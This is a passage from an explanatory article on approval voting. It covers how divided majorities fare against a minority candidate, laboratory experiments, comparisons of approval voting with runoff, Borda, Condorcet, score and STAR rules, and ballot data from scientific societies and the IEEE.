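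In the electorate of 100, Y's campaign can keep X below 40 votes by persuading at least 21 of Y's 28 supporters to approve only Y. Y then wins if enough of X's supporters approve both, but X's campaign can do the same. The two candidates can reduce the risk of Z winning by jointly asking their supporters to approve both, or by agreeing that supporters of whoever trails in the polls will do so. The majority's party can also nominate only one of them. If the party is as disciplined as the Federalists were in 1800, it can have all but one of its voters approve both. If 59 voters approve both and one approves only X, X beats Y by 60 to 59, with Z far behind.

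FairVote, which campaigns for ranked ballots, argues more broadly in *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* that strategic voters will "always" gain a significant advantage over less informed ones. They do gain if X's supporters also approve Y while Y's supporters approve only Y, because Y then wins with 60 to X's 32. But "always" is too strong, because two camps that both vote strategically can elect the candidate they both like least.

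### Why plurality voting is harsher

Under plurality voting, a supporter of Y can help X only by voting for X instead of Y. The table compares plurality and approval voting when everyone in each camp votes the same way.

| Who supports the other camp's candidate | Approval voting: X, Y, Z | Plurality voting: X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| Neither camp | 32, 28, **40** | 32, 28, **40** |
| Y's camp only | **60**, 28, 40 | **60**, 0, 40 |
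| X's camp only | 32, **60**, 40 | 0, **60**, 40 |
| Both camps | **60**, **60**, 40 | 28, 32, **40** |

If X's and Y's supporters all vote for each other's candidate, plurality voting still elects Z, because the majority has only traded votes. The same can happen when only some of them cooperate. Suppose 9 of Y's supporters help X and 13 of X's supporters help Y. Under approval voting, they approve both candidates, so X and Y rise to 41 votes each and beat Z. Under plurality voting, they have to switch their votes, which leaves X with 28 and Y with 32, so Z wins. Plurality voting requires the majority to agree on one candidate, whereas approval voting only requires enough of them to approve both.

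*The Problem of the Divided Majority* (Granić, 2016) gives the US presidential election of 1912 as an example. Theodore Roosevelt, a former Republican president, won 27 percent of the popular vote, William Taft, the sitting Republican president, won 24 percent, and Woodrow Wilson became president with 42 percent. With approval ballots, Roosevelt's and Taft's supporters could have voted for both men, though bitterness between the two might have kept many from doing so.

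### When the majority is unsure which candidate is better

In the game of chicken, X's supporters prefer X whatever they learn. Other majorities are divided because their members want the same thing but have different information about who can deliver it. *One Person, Many Votes* (Bouton and Castanheira, 2012) shows that approval voting can solve the problem of a split majority in such cases.

In the simplest version of their model, either X or Y is the better candidate, but nobody knows which. Every majority voter gets a value of 1 if the better candidate wins, 0 if the other wins and −1 if Z wins. Each has evidence that points to X or Y. This evidence is slightly unreliable, but it points more voters to the better candidate than to the other. A united minority votes for Z. Turnout is random and large, as in the Poisson games of the previous section.

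Bullet votes from everyone would pool the majority's information, because the better candidate would get more of them, but they might elect Z. If everyone shared, Z would lose but the ballots would contain no information about X and Y. Under approval voting, universal sharing is never an equilibrium, and universal bullet voting can be one only when Z is too weak to be a serious threat. Three considerations explain why:

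1. If the majority casts too many bullet votes, Z is a threat. A voter who leans toward X then gains by adding Y, since both of them would rather elect Y than Z.
2. If Y is far behind X, voters who lean toward X add Y for a second reason. They know they may be wrong, and they want Y to be able to win if Y is in fact better.
3. If nearly everyone shares, Z has almost no chance, and a single ballot is most likely to matter between X and Y. Each voter then does best by marking only the candidate who seems better.

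These pressures balance at exactly one rate of approving both majority candidates for each group. Bouton and Castanheira's 2008 version of the paper gives an example in which 40 percent of voters back Z, 36 percent lean toward the better majority candidate and 24 percent lean toward the other. If every voter approved only their favorite, Z would win. In equilibrium, 57 percent of majority voters approve both majority candidates, and the expected scores are 49.7 percent for the better candidate, 44.5 percent for the other and 40 percent for Z. As the electorate grows, the better candidate's chance of winning approaches certainty.

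More voters share when Z is a bigger threat. If Z has only 25 percent support and the majority splits 45 to 30, nobody shares, because bullet votes already elect the better candidate. If Z has 40 percent and the majority splits 48 to 12, about 86 percent share. Better information leads to more sharing here because it widens the gap between X and Y. When voters in the model differ in confidence, the nearly undecided share and the most confident mark only one name.

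Under plurality voting, the majority cannot get both of these benefits in the 40–36–24 example. It can unite behind X or Y and beat Z, but then its members ignore their own evidence and may elect the wrong one. If they follow their evidence instead, Z wins. Both kinds of behavior are equilibria.

The argument depends on voters who could change their minds. In another example from the 2008 version, 40 percent of voters back Z, between 51 and 55 percent are certain that X is better, and the remaining 5 to 9 percent are certain that Y is. In one equilibrium, all of X's supporters approve both X and Y, while Y's supporters approve only Y, so Y wins with 60 percent despite having the fewest supporters. When Z has 40 percent support, such extra equilibria appear once about 3.4 percent of the majority are immovably committed to the same candidate, which is a low threshold for a public election.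 Z still loses in the example, but Y's supporters gain at the expense of X's, much as they do in the game of chicken when X's camp gives way.

Bouton and Castanheira also reject the tie of 1800 as a guide to large elections, because the Electoral College had few voters and party discipline determined how they voted. In a large electorate without such discipline, if every majority voter approved both candidates, each would have a reason to drop the less promising one. This answers the worry about ties, but their answer to the worry about Z still requires a majority with largely common goals.

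### Divided majorities in the laboratory

In laboratory elections, experimenters can create a divided majority by paying participants according to who wins. Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues did this with groups of 14 students in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (1996). Four students in each group earned $1.60 if Orange won, $1.20 if Green won and $0.30 if Blue won. Another four had the same payoffs with Orange and Green swapped. The other six earned $1.90 if Blue won and $0.60 if either rival won. Everyone knew these payoffs, and each group held eight elections in a row.

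Granić had groups of seven voters choose among four candidates. Three voters in each group liked B best, whom the other four liked least. Of those four, two liked A best and two liked C best. All seven ranked D second. Each voter earned 100, 80, 60 or 40 points depending on whether their first, second, third or last choice won, and 100 points were worth 60 euro cents. In some groups, everyone knew everyone's preferences, while in others, voters knew only their own preferences and past results. The table shows how often the majority's least-liked candidate won, with a tie counted as a fraction of a win.

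| Experiment | Plurality | Approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsythe and colleagues, no polls | 26% | 19% | 10% |
| Forsythe and colleagues, with polls | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| Granić, preferences known | 35% | 17% | 7% |
| Granić, preferences unknown | 47% | 24% | 9% |

Approval voting did better than plurality and worse than Borda's method in every row. The differences in the 1996 experiment are weak evidence on their own, because the experiment had only one session for each combination of rule and polling. A test of plurality against the other two rules together gave a *p*-value of 0.064, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

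Without polls, 41 percent of the ballots from Orange's and Green's supporters were bullet votes for their favorite, and 46 percent approved both majority candidates. With polls, 57 percent were bullet votes and 37 percent approved both. Blue still never won an approval election by more than one vote. But about a fifth of the ballots from Blue's supporters were not bullet votes for Blue, which made Blue easier to beat.

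The polls gave participants a chance to bluff. Nearly a quarter of the poll ballots from Orange's and Green's supporters, and about half of those from Blue's, made no sense as real votes. Forsythe and colleagues suggest that the Orange and Green supporters who cast such ballots hoped to exaggerate Blue's strength and frighten the other camp into sharing. Blue's supporters presumably wanted Blue to look harmless. Majority voters did share more when a poll or earlier election had Blue in front. Blue led five approval polls, then lost four of the elections and tied for first in the other. The participants behaved much as the game of chicken predicts, but enough of them usually shared when they could see that Blue might win.

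Under plurality voting, groups learned to coordinate on one candidate. *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1993) found that the winner was usually the majority candidate listed first on the ballot, so even an arbitrary cue can help voters coordinate. In Granić's plurality groups, B often won the first two elections of a series but rarely the last two, by which time approval voting no longer had a significant advantage in defeating B. When preferences were unknown, however, Granić's plurality groups elected D, the Condorcet winner, in only 9 percent of elections, compared with 62 percent under approval voting.

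Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2012), in *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, ran an experiment on a majority whose members shared the same goal. A computer secretly chose a red or a blue jar, and each of 12 voters saw one ball drawn from it, with a two-in-three chance of matching the jar's color. The voters then chose among red, blue and gray, while the computer cast either seven or nine votes for gray. Everyone earned 200 cents if the winner matched the jar, 110 cents if the wrong color won and 20 cents if gray won. Each group held 100 elections.

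With nine votes for gray, all six plurality groups eventually agreed on one color and ignored the balls they drew, but they needed between 21 and 83 elections before that color won reliably. Approval voters began approving both red and blue early on. In the second half of the experiment, they approved both on 24 percent of their ballots when gray had seven votes and on 52 percent when it had nine. The theory predicts higher rates, 36 and 70 percent, if all voters follow the same strategy. Many participants instead specialized. Some always approved both colors, and others always approved only the color of their ball.

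In the second half, approval voters earned an average of 184 cents per election with seven gray votes and 169 with nine. They did better than the plurality groups, which earned 139 and 148, as Bouton and colleagues had predicted. Even if the right color won every other election under approval voting, these averages mean that gray won at most 9 percent of elections with seven gray votes and at most 17 percent with nine. The theory predicted 1.5 percent or less, so gray may have won much more often than predicted.

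The experiments partly support the fear, since approval voting did not reliably protect a divided majority. In the first two experiments, the majority's least-liked candidate won about 15 to 24 percent of elections. But these were demanding tests. With four, four and six voters, Orange or Green needed marks from half of the other camp just to tie with Blue, while X needs marks from only 2/7 of Y's supporters to tie with Z. In Granić's groups, D needed all four majority voters to beat B outright, unless some of B's supporters also marked D. The results do not imply that a candidate like Z would win that often in larger elections. Nor do they suggest that a divided majority would be safer under plurality voting, which did worse in the same conditions, especially before voters had learned to coordinate.

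In other respects, the experiments made cooperation too easy. Orange's and Green's supporters valued their second choice at about 70 percent of the distance from Blue to their favorite, so they had good reason to approve both. In Granić's elections, both majority camps could support D without giving way to each other, and in the experiment with jars everyone in the majority had the same interests. No experiment included a camp that disliked its ally nearly as much as its opponent. The candidates were also only colors or letters, so no ambitious leader could ask for bullet votes, the behavior that worries Nagel most.

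## Comparison with other single-winner rules

The laboratory elections compared approval voting only with plurality voting and Borda's method. Many places already use some form of runoff, and theorists have proposed many other rules. The table applies nine rules to the 100 voters of the running example, where the supporters of A and C again value B at the original 6.

| Rule | How it chooses | Result | Winner |
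|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The most first choices win. | A 40, C 38, B 22 | A |
| Two-round runoff | If nobody has a majority, the two leaders meet in a second election. | A 54, C 46 | A |
| Instant runoff | Voters rank the candidates. The count drops the candidate with the fewest first choices, passes those ballots to the next name, and repeats until someone has a majority. | A 54, C 46 | A |
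| Borda | With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points and a second place 1. | B 122, A 94, C 84 | B |
| Condorcet methods | The Condorcet winner wins if there is one. The methods differ in how they resolve cycles. | B beats A 60–40 and C 62–38 | B |
| Score voting | Voters grade each candidate, here from 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. | B 688, A 456, C 412 | B |
| STAR (score then automatic runoff) | Voters grade from 0 to 5. Of the two candidates with the highest totals, the one whom more voters grade higher wins. | B 344, A 228, C 206; then B 60, A 40 | B |
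| Approval | The most marks win. | Depends on cutoffs | A, B or C |
| Approval with runoff | The two candidates with the most marks meet in a majority vote. | Depends on cutoffs | A or B |

### How runoffs squeeze out the compromise

B would beat either rival head-to-head, but instant runoff eliminates B first. A takes the first choices of voters on one side and C takes those on the other, which leaves B with 22. Of those 22 ballots, 14 transfer to A and 8 to C. C's 38 supporters rank B above A, but instant runoff never counts this preference because C stays in the race until the end. Election reformers call this a center squeeze.

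A special election for Alaska's seat in the US House in August 2022 followed the same pattern. Fox and Bruyns (2025) give the rankings in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*. Mary Peltola had 75,756 first choices, Sarah Palin 59,010 and Nick Begich 53,834. Instant runoff eliminated Begich, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,244 to 86,175. Yet Begich was the Condorcet winner, preferred to Peltola by 87,989 to 79,434 and to Palin by 101,241 to 63,709.

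Under the rules that elect B, the result also depends on how much support voters show for their second choices. If the supporters of A and C rank only their favorite, B loses the two-way count against A by 40 to 22, and a Condorcet method elects A. Under STAR, if every voter gives 5 to the favorite, 1 to the second choice and 0 to the last, the totals are 214 for A, 198 for C and 188 for B, so B misses the runoff and A wins. Reluctance to support second choices thus hurts compromise candidates under several rules, although approval voters can express lukewarm support only by approving the candidate.

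McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, show that voters' reluctance to rank every candidate can matter a great deal. An earlier simulation placed American voters on a left-right line and assumed that they all ranked every candidate. In that simulation, Condorcet methods elected candidates much closer to the median voter than instant runoff did. When McCune and colleagues rebuilt the model with different survey questions and some incomplete rankings, most of the difference disappeared, and Borda's method sometimes elected more moderate candidates than either.

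### Guarantees that hold in every election

Theorists also compare rules by whether they satisfy certain criteria in every possible election. A "no" in the table means that the rule can violate the criterion, even if it rarely does.

| Rule | Always elects a majority's favorite | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Never elects a Condorcet loser | Extra support never hurts the winner | Turning out never backfires | Full support for the favorite is safe | Supporting a second choice never hurts the favorite | Effect of adding a similar candidate |
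|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Splits the vote |
| Two-round runoff | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Splits the vote |
| Instant runoff | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | None |
| Borda | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Can help the pair |
| Condorcet methods | Yes | Yes | Most | Many | No | No | No | Varies by method |
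| Score | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None if grades stay fixed |
| STAR | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Pair can fill the runoff |
| Approval | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None if marks stay fixed |
| Approval with runoff | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Pair can fill the runoff |

Only the last column involves a new candidate, so approval voting's other entries do not depend on whether voters keep their cutoffs when someone enters the race.

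Approval voting can pass over a candidate whom a majority ranks first. Suppose 51 voters rank P > Q > R, 49 rank Q > R > P, and everyone marks their top two choices. Q wins with 100 votes to P's 51. The 51 voters could have elected P by marking P alone, so a united majority can elect its favorite under approval voting, but the rule doesn't ensure that it will. Borda's method can also pass over a majority's favorite, but Fox and Bruyns applied five variants of it to the ballots from 421 American ranked-choice elections and found that this happened rarely or never, depending on the variant.

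**Condorcet winners and losers.** Approval voting can elect a Condorcet loser, as it did with C under some of the cutoffs in the running example. Any rule that ends with a majority vote between two finalists prevents this. Such a rule can still fail to elect a Condorcet winner, because that candidate may not reach the final vote.

Under approval voting, another approval for the winner can only increase the winner's lead. Under instant runoff, extra support can make the winner lose. If 6,000 people in Alaska who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have fallen to 53,010 first choices and been eliminated before Begich. Begich would then have beaten Peltola, the actual winner, by 87,989 to 85,434.

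Voters seem unlikely to plan this, but Fox and Bruyns argue that ordinary campaigning could cause it by accident. A debate or scandal could move 6,000 votes, and nobody would know afterward that the shift had helped the wrong candidate. They therefore favor variants of Borda's method.

Under instant-runoff voting, people can get a worse result by voting than by staying home. In the running example, suppose 17 of C's supporters stay home. C then has 21 first choices and is eliminated before B, who beats A by 43 to 40. The absent voters get their second choice instead of A, their last choice, who would have won if they had voted. With approval voting, this cannot happen to anyone who casts a sincere ballot. Such a ballot can change the winner only to someone the voter marked, and it never raises a candidate above one the voter likes better. Moulin proved that with four or more candidates, voters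 can sometimes get a worse result by voting under every Condorcet method.

C's supporters also do better under instant runoff if nine of them rank B first instead of C. C is then eliminated with 29 first choices to B's 31, and B beats A by 60 to 40. Under approval voting and score voting, voters never need to rate anyone above their favorite, because they can give a compromise candidate the same full support.

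No Condorcet method guarantees that voters never gain by demoting their favorite. In the cyclical electorate from Kloeckner's polls, 10 voters rank K > L > M, 11 rank L > M > K and 12 rank M > K > L. If a method elects M, the first group can rank L above K, which makes L the Condorcet winner and gives the group a result it prefers. If the method elects K, the second group can get M elected by ranking M above L. If it elects L, the third group can get K elected by ranking K above M.

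**Supporting a second choice.** Approval voting's main weakness in the table is that A's supporters can make A lose by also marking B. When everyone else casts a bullet vote, B wins if at least 19 of A's supporters also mark B. Under instant runoff, ranking a second choice can't hurt a voter's favorite, because the second choice is ignored until the favorite is out. For the same reason, instant runoff ignores the preference of C's supporters for B over A, and B, the compromise candidate, is eliminated.

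**Similar candidates.** Suppose A′, a near copy of A, enters the race. Under plurality voting, if A's 40 supporters divide evenly between the two, C wins with 38 votes. In a two-round runoff, the same split sends C and B to the final, and B wins. Instant runoff reunites the divided votes and still elects A. Under Borda's method, a first place among four candidates is worth 3 points. If everyone ranks A just above A′, A gets 194 points and B gets 182, so A wins an election that B would have won without A′.

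Under approval voting, adding A′ does not change the result if voters treat A and A′ alike and leave their other marks unchanged, except that A and A′ tie if A was winning. But voters who follow the average rule change their other marks. When B is worth only 4 to the supporters of A and C, A wins under that rule with 40 votes. Once A′ enters, the average value falls from 4.67 to 3.5 for C's supporters, so they also mark B. The eight B > C > A voters start to mark C for the same reason. The scores are then 60 for B, 46 for C and 40 each for A and A′, so A loses because a candidate just like A entered. Score voting has the same weakness if voters adjust their grades to the set of candidates.

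### Approval voting followed by a runoff

A second round could correct some of approval voting's results. In *Approval with Runoff*, Delemazure, Lang and colleagues (2022) ask whether approval ballots could replace the single-name ballots in the first round of a two-round election. They see benefits in a pause between rounds, when eliminated candidates can negotiate over whom to support, the finalists can debate each other, and voters can reconsider. They leave these benefits out of their analysis and study how the rule behaves if everyone's preferences stay the same.

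In the running electorate, adding a runoff between the two candidates with the most marks can elect the Condorcet winner when ordinary approval voting does not. Suppose A's 40 supporters mark only A, all 22 of B's supporters mark their top two, and 30 of C's 38 supporters also mark B. A then has 54 marks, B has 52 and C has 46. Ordinary approval voting elects A, but a runoff between A and B elects B, the Condorcet winner, by 60 to 40.

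The two candidates with the most marks are not the only possible finalists. Two candidates with the same supporters would give those supporters both places and offer everyone else no real choice. Delemazure and colleagues therefore study a family of rules that choose the pair X and Y with the highest value of

score(X) + score(Y) − α × (ballots that mark both).

At α = 0, the formula selects the two candidates with the most marks. Higher values favor finalists who appeal to different voters. At α = 1, it counts the voters who marked at least one finalist.

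| Value of α | A and B | A and C | B and C | Winner of the runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **106** | 100 | 98 | B |
| 1/2 | 99 | **100** | 79 | A |
| 1 | 92 | **100** | 60 | A |

Every voter marked A or C, so these two make the most diverse pair. Choosing them for the final brings back the squeeze on B, because every voter who marked B also marked a finalist.

If A′ enters with the same 54 marks as A, the two take both places in the final at α = 0, leaving B out. At α = 1 they cannot take both places, because together they count for only 54. But diversity-seeking rules do not guarantee that extra support never hurts a winner. In an example from the paper, two voters mark only A, one marks only B, one marks only C, and ten who rank C > A > B mark all three. A is among the tied winners, because A can face B in the final and win. If the voter who marked only B also marks A, A and B have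 more supporters in common, so A has to face C instead and loses by 11 to 3.

Delemazure and colleagues prove that no way of choosing the finalists can both ensure that extra support never hurts a candidate and prevent similar candidates from changing the result. This holds even if one excludes elections in which some candidate appears on every nonblank ballot.

Under ordinary approval voting, a voter who approves none of the winners cannot get a candidate they approve elected by changing their ballot. The rule also never elects a candidate if every voter prefers a particular rival and at least one voter approves the rival but not the candidate. Another theorem shows that with a runoff, no rule for choosing the finalists can offer both guarantees. In the example with 54, 52 and 46 marks, seven of A's supporters can get A elected by also marking C, their last choice. C then has 53 marks and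 replaces B in the final, which A wins by 54 to 46. These seven ballots are insincere because they mark C but not B, whom the voters prefer to C.

A runoff therefore protects against Condorcet losers, but it removes several of approval voting's other protections. Approving a favorite is no longer always safe, because it can put the favorite in the runoff in place of a compromise candidate who would have had a better chance of winning it. If voters cast only bullet votes, the rule becomes an ordinary two-round runoff and eliminates B in the first round.

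Approval with a runoff performs better on average than in its worst case, which is of order *m*² for total utility. Simulations by Ebadian and colleagues mostly favored majority runoffs, but the benefit depended on the threshold for approval. When thresholds were low and voters marked many names, the runoff helped separate candidates with similar scores, and even a proportional runoff did better than ordinary approval voting. At higher thresholds, ordinary approval voting did better than the proportional runoff but not the majority runoff. Delemazure and colleagues also summarize a 2020 study by Green-Armytage and Tideman, in which approval with a runoff did slightly better overall than a plurality runoff but was worse at resisting strategy and representing voters in the final.

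### Average results when utilities are random

Voting criteria show which failures a rule allows, but not how often they occur. To estimate how often, researchers simulate electorates, assume how people vote under each rule, and compare the winners. For approval voting, they also have to assume a cutoff for how much a voter must like a candidate to approve of them.

Weber's measure of effectiveness, on which a random winner scores 0 and a perfect rule 100 percent, gives the simplest comparison. Weber (1977), in *Comparison of Voting Systems*, considered "random societies." Suppose there are many voters, and each voter's value for each candidate is an independent draw from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Effectiveness then equals the correlation between a candidate's value to a voter and the points that the voter gives that candidate, with both measured relative to the voter's average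 over all *m* candidates. This leads to simple formulas:

- plurality voting: √(3*m*) / (*m* + 1)
- Borda's method: √(*m* / (*m* + 1))
- approval voting if everyone marks exactly *k* names: √(3*mk*(*m* − *k*) / (*m* − 1)) / (*m* + 1)
- approval voting if everyone marks candidates worth at least τ: √(3τ(1 − τ))

The last formula does not depend on the number of candidates, because each candidate's mark depends only on that candidate's value. The table gives some results.

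| Rule and assumed ballots | Effectiveness with 3 candidates | Effectiveness with 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, or approval with only bullet votes | 75% | 50% |
| Approval, top two marked | 75% | 66% |
| Approval, top five marked | – | 83% |
| Approval, average rule | 87.5% | about 87% |
| Approval, τ = 0.5 | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Approval, τ = 0.9 | 52% | 52% |
| Borda | 86.6% | 95% |

With three candidates and the same electorate, approval voting does slightly better than Borda's method under the average rule but much worse than plurality voting when τ is 0.9. With ten candidates, approval voting is about eight points behind Borda's method even when the cutoffs are well placed, because dividing the candidates into two groups omits more of the ranking. This fits Weber's conclusion that Borda's method is nearly as effective as any rule can be when there are many candidates.

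The model of uniform random utilities suits Borda's method unusually well. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) reviews and extends earlier work on the best rule for random utilities. Among rules that use only rankings, average total utility is highest when each place earns points equal to its expected value to the voter. With uniform utilities, these values are evenly spaced, which gives Borda's points. Approval voting can still do slightly better with three candidates because its ballots also depend on whether the voter's middle candidate is closer in utility to the top or the bottom one.

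In a large electorate, independent utilities also make all candidates about equally popular, with almost the same share of first choices, which rarely happens in real elections. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) finds that, in large populations and under more general statistical conditions, Borda's method and approval voting can often identify a candidate with the highest total utility or close to it.

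*A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984) compares the efficiency of voting rules under both random utilities and spatial models, with varying numbers of candidates, voters and political dimensions. Borda's, Black's and Coombs's methods, which all use rankings, did well. Black's method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the Borda winner, while Coombs's method repeatedly drops the candidate with the most last places. Approval voting and the two kinds of runoff had mixed but generally intermediate results, and plurality voting did badly.

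### Electorates built from surveys

Merrill and Tideman (1991), in *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, took utilities from surveys instead of inventing them. They used "feeling thermometer" scores that American respondents gave to presidential candidates between 1972 and 1984, and tried several assumptions about how approval voters behave. The winners under approval voting and a Condorcet method had very similar average utility, while plurality winners had significantly less.

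A much larger comparison of this kind covers 54 rules. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, took ratings of politicians from 610 German surveys and formed an electorate for every possible set of three politicians in each survey, 126,637 in all. Approval voters marked every candidate they rated at or above their own average for the three. The researchers measured two things, assuming at first that everyone voted honestly:

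- *efficiency*: how often the rule elected the candidate with the highest total rating
- *resistance to strategy*: how often no group of voters could change their ballots and elect someone they all preferred to the honest winner

| Rule | Efficiency | Resistance to strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting, original ratings | 100% | 18.14% |
| Score voting, ratings stretched to each voter's full scale | 95.50% | 70.29% |
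| Borda | 95.42% | 62.26% |
| Approval, average rule | 95.37% | 71.88% |
| Minimax, a Condorcet method | 95.19% | 84.61% |
| Condorcet–Hare | 95.16% | 98.04% |
| Instant runoff | 94.45% | 98.04% |
| Plurality | 90.27% | 77.49% |
| Favorite of a randomly chosen voter | 51.81% | 100% |

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Condorcet–Hare elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant-runoff winner otherwise. Score voting is perfectly efficient by definition, because simulated voters report the same numbers that the test adds up. Once voters stretch their ratings to use the full scale, score voting does little better than approval voting.

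Approval voting does well on efficiency in this study. Only score voting with the original ratings beats it by more than 0.2 points, and plurality voting is about five points behind. But this result depends on voters using the average rule. If everyone approves only one candidate, approval voting becomes plurality voting and its efficiency falls to 90.27 percent. If everyone approves two of the three candidates, it becomes anti-plurality voting, under which the candidate with the fewest last places wins, and its efficiency falls to 87.66 percent. The choice of cutoff therefore changes approval voting's efficiency by nearly eight points, while the gap between Borda's method and instant runoff is about one point.

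The researchers repeated the comparison with American surveys, two spatial models and two models of random rankings. The German surveys, the American surveys and an eight-dimensional spatial model gave very similar results. A one-dimensional spatial model and a model in which all rankings are equally likely gave less typical results, and the researchers consider both models less realistic.

The rules differ much more in their resistance to strategy than in their efficiency, so Green-Armytage and colleagues recommend Condorcet–Hare. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) earlier found that instant runoff was the least vulnerable of eight rules and that Borda, Coombs, approval and score voting were the most vulnerable.

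Part of approval voting's low resistance in these figures reflects voters' freedom to move their approval cutoff. The test counts only the average rule's ballot as honest, so it classes a voter who drops a second choice as strategic, even though a bullet vote is also sincere in the usual sense. The test also measures only whether some group could change the result, not how likely the group is to organize, what its members need to know, or how other voters would respond.

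In the running electorate, the opportunities for tactical voting differ from rule to rule. Under score voting, A's 40 supporters can elect A by giving B a 0 instead of a 6, which reduces B's total to 448, below A's 456. Under STAR, the same tactic leaves B in the runoff, where B still wins. But if all 40 also give C one point, C replaces B as a finalist and A wins. Under approval voting with the average rule, B still wins by 60 to 40 if A's supporters stop approving B. Instant runoff does well in the German data but is vulnerable here, because nine of C's supporters can elect B by ranking B first.

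Strategic voting also does not always make the winner worse. In Lehtinen's simulations, strategic approval voters still elected the candidate with the highest total utility in a large share of cases. A rule's resistance to strategy is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of how good its winners are when voters act strategically.

Some researchers who compare voting rules also argue for particular ones. Green-Armytage and colleagues favor Condorcet–Hare, Fox and Bruyns favor variants of Borda's method, and Brams and Weber have long promoted approval voting. Their advocacy is a reason to check which ballots their calculations assume, but not to dismiss the calculations, which other researchers can repeat. The rules also choose the same winner in real elections more often than the debate might suggest. Fox and Bruyns cite a study of American ranked-choice elections in which even the two methods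 that disagreed most, plurality voting and a variant of Borda's method, chose the same winner about 76 percent of the time.

### A polarized electorate and a strict cutoff

*Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) places voters and candidates in a two-dimensional political space and tests rules in eight fixed scenarios, each with 5,000 or 6,000 voters. The best winner is the candidate closest to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all voters. In three less polarized scenarios, Borda's method, score voting and Schulze's method chose the same winner and did better than plurality voting.

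The hardest scenario has a right-wing cluster with 55 percent of voters, a left-wing cluster with 45 percent, and a centrist candidate between them. Plurality voting, both kinds of runoff, and approval voting all elected a candidate from the larger cluster. The winner under plurality and the runoffs was 0.232 from the geometric median, while the centrist was 0.028 away. The ranking of the rules stayed the same in 200 repetitions, but these drew new voters from the same distribution and kept the candidates and the approval rule unchanged.

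In this simulation, a voter approves every candidate within a fixed multiple of the distance to the voter's favorite. Voters very close to their favorite therefore have the strictest cutoffs. Someone 0.05 from a right-wing candidate and 0.24 from the centrist approves the centrist only if the multiple is at least 4.8, while someone 0.12 from each approves both at any multiple. In a polarized electorate, most voters have a candidate close by, so many ballots leave out the centrist under this rule.

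If each of these voters instead approved every candidate within the same radius, 0.4, about nine in ten would approve the centrist and roughly six in ten would approve the leading right-wing candidate. Approval voting would then elect the centrist in the scenario where Mukherjee lists it among the rules that fail.

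## Evidence from elections and field experiments

In Mukherjee's simulation, whether the centrist wins depends on an assumed cutoff. Ballots from real elections show how many candidates people mark, but they are less informative about whether the winner was a good choice. Judging that requires a second measure, such as rankings or a two-way vote, which few elections provide.

### How many names voters mark

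The most detailed records come from scientific societies, several of which adopted approval voting in the late 1980s. Brams and Fishburn published counts for the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). *On the model dependence of majority preference relations* (Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley, 2002) tabulates ballots from 12 elections, including those in the other three rows of the table below. The table leaves out ballots that marked nobody or everybody, since these cannot affect the result.

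| Election | Candidates | Ballots | Marked one name | Marks per ballot | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Management Sciences, 1985 (nonbinding) | 3 | 1,428 | 49% | 1.51 | 68% |
| MAA, 1987 | 5 | 3,924 | 79% | 1.28 | 32% |
| IEEE, 1988 | 4 | 54,204 | 62% | 1.49 | 51% |
| Society for Social Choice and Welfare, 1999 | 3 | 67 | 94% | 1.06 | 45% |
| Society for Judgment and Decision Making | 3 | 66 | 83% | 1.17 | 47% |

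Most voters in the four binding elections cast bullet votes, approving only one candidate. Less than a third of voters in the MAA election approved of the winner. The winner led by 848 to 660 among the bullet votes alone, so the approvals on ballots marked for more than one candidate probably did not change the result.

The MAA's voters would have marked about 2.5 names each if they had followed the average rule, which Weber recommended for such elections, and if their opinions of the five candidates had been spread evenly over a scale. They marked about half that many. One possible reason is that many members knew only one of the candidates. Brams and Fishburn note that elections are not a pressing concern in most scientific societies, and only about 13 percent of the MAA's members voted in this one.

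Dartmouth College students also elected their student body president by approval voting, from 2011 to 2016. In 2014 and 2016, more than 80 percent of voters approved only one candidate. The winner was approved by 41 percent of voters in 2011, 32 percent in 2012, and less than 40 percent in 2013, 2014 and 2016. Dartmouth's alumni used the rule to choose nominees for the college's board of trustees until 2009, when they voted by 82 to 18 percent to replace it with traditional runoffs.

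High rates of bullet voting fit FairVote's warning about strategic voters but do not prove it. In the 1999 election of the Society for Social Choice and Welfare, whose members study voting rules, two candidates finished two votes apart, with a third far behind. A strategic supporter of the third candidate would also have marked the front-runner they preferred. Only 2 of the 13 voters who marked the third candidate did so. The other 11 may not have known who was leading or may have disliked both front-runners, but their ballots do not look like attempts to influence a close race.

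### Why the engineers adopted the rule and dropped it

The IEEE's board adopted approval voting in November 1987, after a petition candidate nearly won the institute's 1986 election for president-elect. Irwin Feerst, a critic of the IEEE's leadership, ran against two nominees of the board. He won 35 percent of the 52,405 votes cast, beating one nominee and finishing 242 votes behind the other. The board considered a runoff but judged a second round too expensive. Feerst objected that the switch to approval voting was a deliberate move to undermine his candidacy.

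When Feerst ran again in 1988, he finished last of four candidates, with the approval of about 20 percent of voters. Many members voted against him by marking all three of his opponents. Of the 5,985 voters who marked exactly three names, 5,605 did so.

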